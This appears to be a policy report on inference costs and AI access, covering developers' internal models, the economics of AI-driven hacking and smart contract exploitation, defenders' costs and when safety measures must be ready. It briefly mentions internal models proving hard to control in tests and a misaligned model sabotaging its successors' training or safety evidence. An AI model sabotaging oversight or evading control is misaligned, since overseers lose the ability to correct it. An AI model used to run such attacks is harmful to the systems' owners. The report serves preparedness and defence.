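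OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company did it. OpenAI had started training a new model on 28 August and found it much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, it set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample.

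Early on, nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe. OpenAI then gave this solution to the Navier–Stokes agents, moved agents over from other problems and shared the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 more hours to put it in a form that a computer could check.

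Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the Navier–Stokes problem had cost "millions of dollars". An estimate from list prices is similar: the agents generated about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, which would have cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, used the same price to value the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems at $15 million. Neither estimate includes input tokens, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the new model costs to run.

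The $6.5 million total comes to $650 for each of the 10,000 agents. Many individuals could pay for one such agent, but few organisations would pay for all 10,000 to work on a question they might be unable to answer. The Euler result was much cheaper. If the agents that produced it generated tokens at about the same rate, their output would have cost tens of thousands of dollars at list prices, which a university research group could raise.

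But no university could have bought it, because the model was not for sale. It was still in training, so OpenAI may not have been withholding it for safety. A developer's staff can use a new model before it is finished, so for a time they always have a better model than anyone else. They can also act quickly. OpenAI started the first agents the same day it heard the rumours, without having to apply for a grant or ask a provider for more capacity.

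Outsiders with less computing power also made progress. Willison writes that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol. They solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did so first. Their time and expertise made up for some of the difference in computing power, though few people have as much of either.

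### Models that developers hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In a review that June, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

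On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards redirected some requests to a weaker model. Most users waited about two months for this level of general ability, but still could not freely use the hacking skills that had worried the company.

One test of whether price or policy limits access to a model is who could use it if it were free. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to vetted users, at the same list price as Fable 5.2. Making Mythos 5.2 free would still exclude everyone who failed the vetting, so policy alone explains the difference in access between the two. The evidence that policy alone explains the limit on customers in April is weaker. Anthropic gave only security as its reason, but limiting the number of customers also saves chips, so a shortage could have influenced the decision.

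Safety policy can also restrict a developer's own staff. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have what it classes as critical cyber capabilities, and after that researchers could run the model only in more secure environments. This restriction caused the 59% drop in the chips assigned to Astra. OpenAI had both the money and the chips available, and it released GPT-6 Astra to customers about a month later.

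*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. It reports that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had been hard or impossible to control in tests. Staff were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

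The sources are anonymous, and neither company has announced such a policy. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The employees' main worry was that executives would put profit first and release the models anyway. That suggests companies are under commercial pressure to sell strong models rather than hoard them, though a company could also profit by keeping a model to itself and selling what it produces. Some of the people Mills spoke to favour a version of this, in which companies would sell products for business, science or mathematics without giving customers the underlying model.

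If developers did keep their best models to themselves, access would be more unequal than any price could make it. Governments and large companies could still pay $1 million for access, but only the developer and whomever it chose could use an internal-only model. Keeping a model internal also "doesn't make it safe", as Anthropic's spokesperson said. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious security incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

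### Competition from cheap models

Competition is the strongest evidence against lasting concentration. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so a company that sells a closed model soon has to compete with open-weight models of similar capability. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that GPT-5.6 Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

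Competition among the closed developers has pushed prices down too. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens on 1 September, but cancelled the increase three weeks before it was due, PYMNTS reports. Between the start of August and early September, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Ramp's economist thinks Anthropic can still charge somewhat more than OpenAI but is losing its ability to do so.

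Some of these low prices may not last. Google's introductory price of $0.75 for Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on 1 January. American businesses have so far made little direct use of the alternatives. Only 3.6% of Ramp's customers use open-source or Chinese models, though that figure may miss companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines. The low share suggests that open-weight models help most buyers by holding down the price of closed ones.

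Cheap models also can't remove the advantage of scale. Ten thousand copies of an open-weight model need roughly as much hardware whoever runs them.

### What stays concentrated, and for how long

A large budget gives only a brief advantage in ordinary use of good AI. A person with a modest budget can match a recent leading score within weeks or months, and a subscriber often doesn't have to wait at all. The advantage lasts longer for work that needs thousands of agents. Suppose a research group has $50,000 for a run like the one on Navier–Stokes, whose output alone would have cost $6.5 million. The group must wait 1.9 years if costs fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for test questions, or three years if they fall fivefold a year. Costs may well fall more slowly for work this difficult than for test questions.

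| Capability | Who has it first | What keeps others out | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks at a leading score | Anyone who can pay list price | Price | Up to about six months |
| Thousands of frontier agents on one problem | Developers and very rich organisations | Price and chips | Two to three years for a $50,000 budget |
| The most dangerous skills of a model on sale | Vetted users | The developer's safeguards | Until a rival offers them with fewer limits |
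| Models not yet on sale | The developer's staff | Unfinished training or safety policy | About two months for Mythos-class ability, with no limit for an internal-only model |

For hacking skills, the limit may be how capable open-weight models are. They lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general capability. On Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skills, the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. With the same lag, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend when it appeared.

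By the time the research group can afford its 10,000 agents, the developers will be able to run many more, on better models. OpenAI's researchers quadrupled their use in two months, while even a 13-fold yearly fall in costs lets a fixed budget buy only about one and a half times as much after two months. The company can't keep growing its use this fast for long, since doubling every month would multiply it about 4,000-fold in a year. While this growth lasts, outsiders fall further behind in how much AI work they can do, even as they gain access to each old capability.

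The evidence therefore supports Ord's worry about developers more than his worry about rich and poor customers. Customers who paid more for a released model gained an advantage that competitors soon eroded, while employees of the company that built the next model had access to it when no customer could buy it.

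## Misuse that needs only a few successes

High running costs deter some attackers much more than others. A scammer who targets millions of strangers needs each attempt to be cheap, because almost all of them fail. A spy or terrorist who needs only one success can pay far more for it than a business would pay for routine work.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is profitable on average if

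p × G − c > 0

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. The table applies this condition to two invented attacks.

| | Mass attack | Attack on one rich target |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Gain from a success | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Expected gain per attempt | $1 | $500,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $2 | $20,000 |
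| Average profit | −$1 | $480,000 |
| Average profit after a tenfold price cut | $0.80 | $498,000 |

A million attempts at the mass attack would lose $1 million at the original price but make a profit of $800,000 after the cut. The attack on the rich target would pay well at either price, and the cut would raise its profit by less than 4%.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, add the cost of preparing an attack, which the attacker pays once and spreads over all the victims. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly ignored obscure software. They have also treated all victims alike, since studying each one took too much human time. Cheap models could make both attacks on obscure software and personally tailored blackmail profitable.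 Carlini and colleagues found that some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected falling prices to change that. A model's unreliability matters little here, because a flaw it invents wastes only one of the attacker's attempts.

AI does little to change the limits on what an attacker can gain from each success. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) agreed that the size of a ransom depends mainly on what the victim can pay, and much less on the attacker's skill. Cheaper AI therefore matters for ransom attacks mostly because it allows more attempts.

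Attackers who don't want money are limited by their budget rather than by whether an attack is profitable. With a budget B and a cost of c per attempt, they can make B ÷ c attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, their chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c). For example, with a budget of $100,000 and a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of success is about 10% at $10,000 an attempt and 63% at $1,000. At $100, success is almost certain. A high price can therefore make success unlikely even for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but further price cuts make little difference once success is almost certain. The formula applies only if attempts fail independently and the attacker can recognise a success.

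### Revenue and cost in the smart contract study

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. A thief who finds a flaw in one can sometimes take the money directly, so researchers can put a dollar value on the flaw. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, had AI agents look for flaws in 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known vulnerabilities. All testing was in simulation.

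| GPT-5, one run per contract | |
|---|---|
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Vulnerable contracts found | 2 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue from each | $1,847 |
| Average profit from each | $109 |

With about a 0.07% chance of success, each run had an expected gain of $1.30, only eight cents more than it cost. A 7% rise in that cost would have turned the profit into a loss, while halving it would have raised the total profit ninefold, from $218 to $1,956.

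Two finds are too few to estimate the success rate reliably. The true rate could plausibly be an eighth of the measured rate, which would make the search a clear loss, or more than three times the measured rate. The figures also leave out the attacker's own time. Attackers compete with each other, too. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real thief exploited it and took about $1,000. If many people run the same search, most of them will pay for it and find that someone else has already taken the money.

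Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%. Xiao and colleagues calculate that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successes from the same computation as six months earlier. The actual gain may be smaller, because the token counts cover only successful runs, and most of the $3,476 spent running GPT-5 went on contracts where it found nothing.

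Better models raised revenue much faster than cheaper tokens cut costs. On contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, simulated revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million in a year, doubling about every 1.3 months. Two of the flaws accounted for 92% of the total value, so the exact growth rate is not very informative. Still, the 900-fold rise in revenue far exceeds even the 13-fold yearly fall in costs that Roodman and Bye measured.

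*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) estimates that if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw of the kind tested, an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth about $6,000. This roughly follows from the cost and success rate of the most expensive model tested, which averaged $3.59 a run and succeeded on 54.2% of contracts known to be vulnerable. The cheapest models succeeded on only about 16% but cost one or two cents a run. By the same arithmetic, each of their successes would cost between $60 and $130, which would make much smaller targets profitable.

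### Paying more for a single success

High running costs make most theft of a model's parameters less rewarding, but Ord makes an exception for someone who needs the model for only a few tasks, such as getting information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. If extra inference improves performance, a person willing to spend heavily can get dangerous capabilities from more models.

Suppose each tenfold increase in spending raises a model's success rate by ten percentage points. A model that succeeds 40% of the time at $10 would then succeed 60% of the time at $1,000. If a better model reached 60% at $10, no business would pay 100 times as much to get the same result from the weaker one, but an attacker who couldn't access the better model might.

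The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has found this pattern in hacking. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60.

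As the budget per attempt grows, the average cost per success first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A business would set its budget near the point where the average cost is lowest, but an attacker who could gain $5 million would have reason to go well past it.

Later results show larger effects. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, frontier models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they reached the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), all ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so tests with smaller budgets can miss what a well-funded attacker could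 do.

AISI also simulates attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator. None of the models in that study finished the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

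A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeded in three runs out of ten would cost about $280 per completed attack, although the newer models may cost more to run. That cost would hardly deter anyone who wanted to break into one such network. But the simulated networks are small and have no active defenders, and the agent already has access when it starts. An attacker on a real network might get only one attempt before someone noticed.

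#### Where money can't replace a better model

Ord's argument depends on weaker models continuing to make progress as spending rises, but some stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on the 32-step attack before it used up its budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the same run costs about $46 on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. A joint British and American test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, was much worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. An attacker may therefore have to wait for a better open-weight model, however much they can spend.

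The evidence is also much stronger for hacking than for Ord's example of weapons. AISI finds that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. HealthBench doesn't measure knowledge of weapons, but someone who asks for dangerous scientific advice may likewise have no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

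Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a search with Mythos Preview in which 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. In 2024, a broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for a working, secret way into an iPhone. If the search were the only expense, a $20,000 search for a $5 million reward would pay for itself with only a 0.4% chance of success. But turning a flaw into a reliable attack on a well-protected device takes more work, and Pesoli and colleagues warn against assuming that the price of doing so will fall to the cost of running a model. They also note that attackers often have cheaper options, such as buying stolen passwords.

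### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same cheap models, and they have an advantage if they search first, because a developer who finds a flaw before release can fix it before any attacker sees the code. A price cut helps the owner of a new smart contract as much as it helps a thief, since the figures for GPT-5 imply that the owner could spend $1.22 on a search to avoid an expected theft of $1.30.

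Organisations that control their own software provide good evidence of this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. AISI used a model to find a serious weakness in AISI's own computing platform for under £150 in tokens.

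Repairs of this kind hurt mass attackers most. Suppose defenders fix enough flaws to cut an attacker's chance of success to a twentieth of its previous level in both of the invented examples. After the tenfold price cut, the mass attack costs 20 cents an attempt and brings in only five cents, so it is no longer profitable. The attack on the rich target costs $2,000 and still has an expected gain of $25,000. Defenders would have to remove nearly every flaw to make that attack unprofitable.

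#### Slow repair

Cheaper models speed up the search for flaws much more than their repair. Much of the world's software relies on open-source code that volunteers maintain. While only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic offered to find flaws in this code. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to the company's count quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The security company VulnCheck put the number of repairs at only 202 by September. Another 2,096 flaws were on record as reported but not as fixed.

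These counts probably understate the repairs, since some projects fix flaws without announcing them. Many of the reports were also too recent in May for maintainers to have had a fair chance to act on them. Schneier (2026), a security expert, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company had withheld the details needed to check its claims. But Anthropic describes a shortage of people to verify and repair flaws, and some maintainers asked it to report them more slowly.

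Each vulnerability report takes time to check, even if it turns out to be wrong. In an earlier search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that paying experts to check that many reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Volunteers do such work unpaid. If a price cut doubles the number of reports and the volunteers can't work any faster, the extra reports wait to be checked, and attackers with the same models can look for the same flaws in the meantime.

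Delay can remove most of the benefit of finding a flaw. In Gervais and Zhou's simulations of past thefts, defenders succeeded 86–89% of the time when they detected a flaw immediately, but only 6–21% of the time after a week's delay. Some contracts have no one who can repair them. Xiao and colleagues couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one of the two contracts that GPT-5 found vulnerable.

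#### Defenders with little money

An outside defender usually earns much less from a flaw than a thief does. Gervais and Zhou calculate that a flaw must be worth $60,000 for a defender's search to be profitable, ten times the attacker's threshold. A tenfold gap would arise if the reward for reporting a flaw were a tenth of what a thief could steal. Cheaper inference lowers both thresholds but leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so some flaws would still be profitable to exploit but not to report. Owners could close the gap by paying larger rewards or by searching for flaws themselves.

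Defenders also have to monitor their networks constantly, while an attacker can choose when to spend money. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of automated network defence, calculates that having Claude Opus 4.7 read every event on its test network would cost about $37 million a year. Using the much weaker GPT-4o mini would cost $1.1 million. Giving Opus a short summary once a minute instead would cost about $2,000. A poorly funded defender would gain far more from that design than from a tenfold price cut, provided the summaries kept the signs of an attack.

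Staff time is a further expense. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models AI use in teams that monitor organisations for attacks, and finds that most options would lose money at current prices. Whether AI pays depends mainly on how much it can do without staff checking its output, provided it is accurate enough to trust. An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts doesn't need those checks, but a hospital's security team does, because it can't safely let a model shut down computers on a false alarm.

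## When safety measures must be ready

Repairing software, testing a medical system and passing a law can each take months or years. People who want a safety measure ready in time therefore have to start well before the risk is widespread:

latest start = date the capability first appears + affordability delay − time needed to prepare

If a group can afford a capability 1.8 years after it first appears, and a safety measure takes three years to prepare, work on it has to begin more than a year before the capability exists.

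### From prices to dates

If the cost falls by the same factor each year, the affordability delay in years is log(starting cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly factor). Suppose a capability initially costs $10,000 per task and a group can pay $100, so the cost has to fall 100-fold. This takes 2.9 years if the cost falls fivefold a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's rough range. It takes 1.8 years at the 13-fold average that Roodman and Bye measured, and 1.1 years at the 75-fold rate they found for new levels of performance.

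Costs fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. The last column of the table assumes that the logarithm of this rate falls evenly over those two years and that the rate then stays at 4.7-fold.

| Fall needed | Fivefold a year | 13-fold a year | 75-fold a year | Slowing from 75-fold to 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |
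| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 10,000-fold | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

With the slowing rate, the first tenfold fall in cost takes seven months and the fourth takes 18. Rich buyers therefore get the capability sooner than they would at the average rate, and the poorest get it later. A plan based on the 13-fold average would be four or five months late for buyers who need a 10-fold or 100-fold fall.

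The formula leaves out several things that can change the date. If the group's budget doubles every year while costs fall 13-fold, the 1.8 years shrinks to 1.4. A developer can refuse to sell to the group, but that restriction can end suddenly if someone publishes or steals the model. Many uses also need laboratories, staff or human checking, which don't get cheaper as inference does.

How fast costs will fall is uncertain because the fastest estimates come from test questions, not long projects. If costs fell 40% a year, as in Zhu's index of list prices, a 100-fold drop would take nine years. But the index's average includes models that a careful buyer would avoid, so it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would pay. Costs can also fall suddenly, as they did on FrontierMath in mid-2026. Where a delay in safety measures would be very harmful, it makes sense to plan for the early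 end of the range.

### Leaders first, then everyone else

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the order in which different groups reach a capability. They write about the cost of training, but much of their reasoning also applies to inference. If i is the money an actor invests and p is the performance it gets, then in year t

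p = fₜ(i)

Every year, better chips and algorithms raise fₜ(i), the performance that an investment i buys in year t. The same money therefore buys better performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. An actor also needs less money to reach a fixed performance, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

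Suppose a capability would cost $1 billion to develop today and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company that can spend $100 million can develop it in one year, a smaller company with $1 million in three, and an individual with $10,000 in five. By then, the first company's $100 million buys 10,000 times as much effective computation as the capability needs, so it may have found several newer capabilities.

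Large investors are likely to encounter dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a capability spreads to malicious or irresponsible actors the critical period. They recommend that governments require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. The period can begin without anyone noticing, because a developer may overlook a dangerous capability that users discover after release.

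The simple model assumes that all actors keep their spending constant, benefit equally from new techniques and use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, leaders increase their spending and keep some techniques secret, which widens their lead. But someone who could never train a frontier model can rent one as soon as it is released. The critical period then depends on the price of inference and the provider's safeguards, and may be over at release for anyone who needs only a few runs.

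During the critical period, leaders could use their better models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This will work less well if cheaply trained models catch up with the best ones, as forecast in a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026). Leaders could still run more copies, however. In some fields, even a better model may not help enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

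### The adaptation period

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that society should use this time to prepare for capabilities it expects to spread. She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into models.

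Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths, but she objects that the computation needed for any fixed capability keeps falling. A government can monitor the most advanced systems by watching a few huge data centres, but to stop anyone from using AI to engineer smallpox, it would eventually have to watch gaming computers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

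The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner's examples of preparation include training critical infrastructure operators, building defensive software with the best models, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them as a sketch and leaves the details to specialists. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already proposed a general framework for reducing the harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

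Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping a new model's parameters private for a time, and researchers can forecast the capability earlier. Forecasting it a year earlier gives defenders as much extra time as delaying its spread by a year, without restricting anyone's access.

The buffer may still be too short. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, and by six or seven months in hacking ability. That gap is long enough to fix many known flaws but probably too short to replace a power grid's old equipment. Toner acknowledges this problem and doubts that the strategy would work if AI advanced fast enough to create several new threats at once.

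She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. Inference scaling could have this effect. When AISI tested agents with budgets of 50 million tokens, it gave them a tool that compressed their history so they could keep working. Anyone could add such a tool to an open-weight model they had already downloaded. However, the older models in the study gained less from larger budgets than the newer ones did, which limits how much an older model could suddenly improve.

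When attack is far easier than defence, extra time may not produce an adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict such capabilities before they spread. Toner's argument is stronger for software, where defenders can often repair a flaw once they know about it. She doesn't apply it to AI systems that try to take control for themselves, because society has little experience of adapting to that kind of threat.

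### Deadlines by kind of risk

Price affects some deadlines much more than others:

| Kind of use | When safety measures must be ready | Delay from high prices |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own use | Before staff give the model access to important systems | None |
| Misuse that needs a few expensive runs | Before release, or before anyone could steal the model | None for a rich attacker |
| High-stakes roles | Before each reduction in human oversight | Usually small compared with approval and testing |
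| Cheap mass use | Before an attempt costs less than it gains on average | Months to years |

A developer can use a model before it is finished. OpenAI put agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem four days after it began training the model they ran on. The EU's rules apply only once a model is on the market, so they would not yet apply to this use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats AI companies as the most likely early setting for sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend. Such a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

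Cost does appear in one of Anthropic's thresholds. The company considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If a model could do this at 100 times the cost of the staff, its cost would have to fall 20-fold to reach the threshold. That would take 1.2 years if costs fell 13-fold a year, or 1.9 years if they fell fivefold a year. Anthropic would have this much warning only if it tested the model at the higher cost. A company in a hurry might also pay more than five times human wages to finish its research sooner. The threshold partly covers this case, because it also applies if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, whatever the cost.

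High launch prices offer little protection against an attack that needs only a few successes. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. If such a team could pay the launch price, safeguards would have to work from the first day of sale, and security against theft would have to be ready before then.

In hospitals and utilities, the deadline for safety measures depends on when the institution relaxes human control. In Utah's acne pilot, for example, the evidence for each stage must be ready before physicians reduce their review, however cheap the model is.

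The delay formula is most useful for mass misuse. In the invented mass attack, each attempt costs $2 and brings in $1 on average. The attack breaks even after about three months if costs fall 13-fold a year, or five months if they fall fivefold. An attack that costs 100 times what it brings in would take one to three years to break even. But if better models also raise the success rate, as they did in the smart contract study, the attack becomes profitable sooner than these estimates.

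### Testing at tomorrow's budgets

A test with a small token budget can miss a capability that is already available to users who can pay for more tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds on 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

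Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. None of the models AISI tested completed its 32-step simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. But a budget 20 times larger lengthened the best models' time horizon only sevenfold, to about 14 hours, so the models' ability was also a limit.

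Progress can also look slower than it is when tests limit how many tokens a model can use. In February 2026, AISI estimated that hacking horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same difference applied to the earlier estimate, the doubling time would be about three months, and a forecast based on the smaller limit would overestimate how long defenders have to prepare.

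A tester who wants to know what ordinary users will be able to do in t years can set

test budget = what users can pay today × (yearly factor of decline)ᵗ

If users can pay $10 a task, a tester can estimate roughly what cheaper successor models may do for that price in two years by spending more per task now. The tester would spend $250 a task if costs fall fivefold a year, or $1,690 if they fall 13-fold. The cost of running any one model usually falls more slowly, because much of the overall decline comes from new models. To assess the risk from a wealthy attacker, the tester needs no forecast and should test at the attacker's full budget now.

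The number of attempts matters as well as the budget for each. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts at $10 each. A test with 1,000 attempts would have a 90% chance of producing no successes. A team with $1 million could make 100,000 attempts, and would almost certainly succeed at least once if the attempts were independent and nobody stopped the team.

Developers can afford large tests. AISI's runs with Claude Opus cost $85 per 100 million tokens, so a billion-token run would cost $850. Five such runs on each of 100 tasks would cost $425,000, which is little next to a $1 billion training run but more than most university groups could pay. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It is also trying to define the smallest informative budget for a test, by checking whether more spending still lets a model complete harder tasks.

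METR notes that one score at a fixed budget is enough for most purposes if performance reliably levels off at low spending. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that performance can level off either because extra computation doesn't help or because the test's rules prevent the model from using it. They recommend publishing performance at a range of budgets and using the same range when comparing generations of models.

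In the abstract of his 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1, proposes that companies update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of computation. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI already treats any single measurement of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound. That is sensible, but deciding whether to release a model also requires an estimate of how far its true capability might exceed the bound. AISI now tests frontier models at several compute budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

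### Laws that count training computation

Several laws use training computation to determine which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, with a separate revenue test for some requirements. These thresholds are easy to apply and exempt most developers, but they don't count the computation used for users' inference.

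Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The smaller model is below both thresholds and the larger one is above both. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a similar exchange rate: a developer that uses a tenth of the training computation needs about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference for the same performance. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a task that normally costs one cent, this implies:

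| To perform like a model trained with | Inference needed | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 times as much | $0.25 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 630 times as much | $6.30 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16,000 times as much | $158 |

A business would rarely pay 16,000 times the usual price, but someone who needed one dangerous answer could. As inference gets cheaper, more people can afford to make a model below the threshold perform like one above it. Distillation into small models also makes the thresholds less effective.

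The table probably makes this substitution look easier than it is. Performance often levels off before a user can increase inference that much, although OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. MIRI finds that models trained with more computation score higher at any inference budget, and that larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks. The most dangerous work may therefore still need a model above the threshold. Ord also thinks the thresholds are worth keeping, because the strongest systems will probably combine heavy training with heavy inference.

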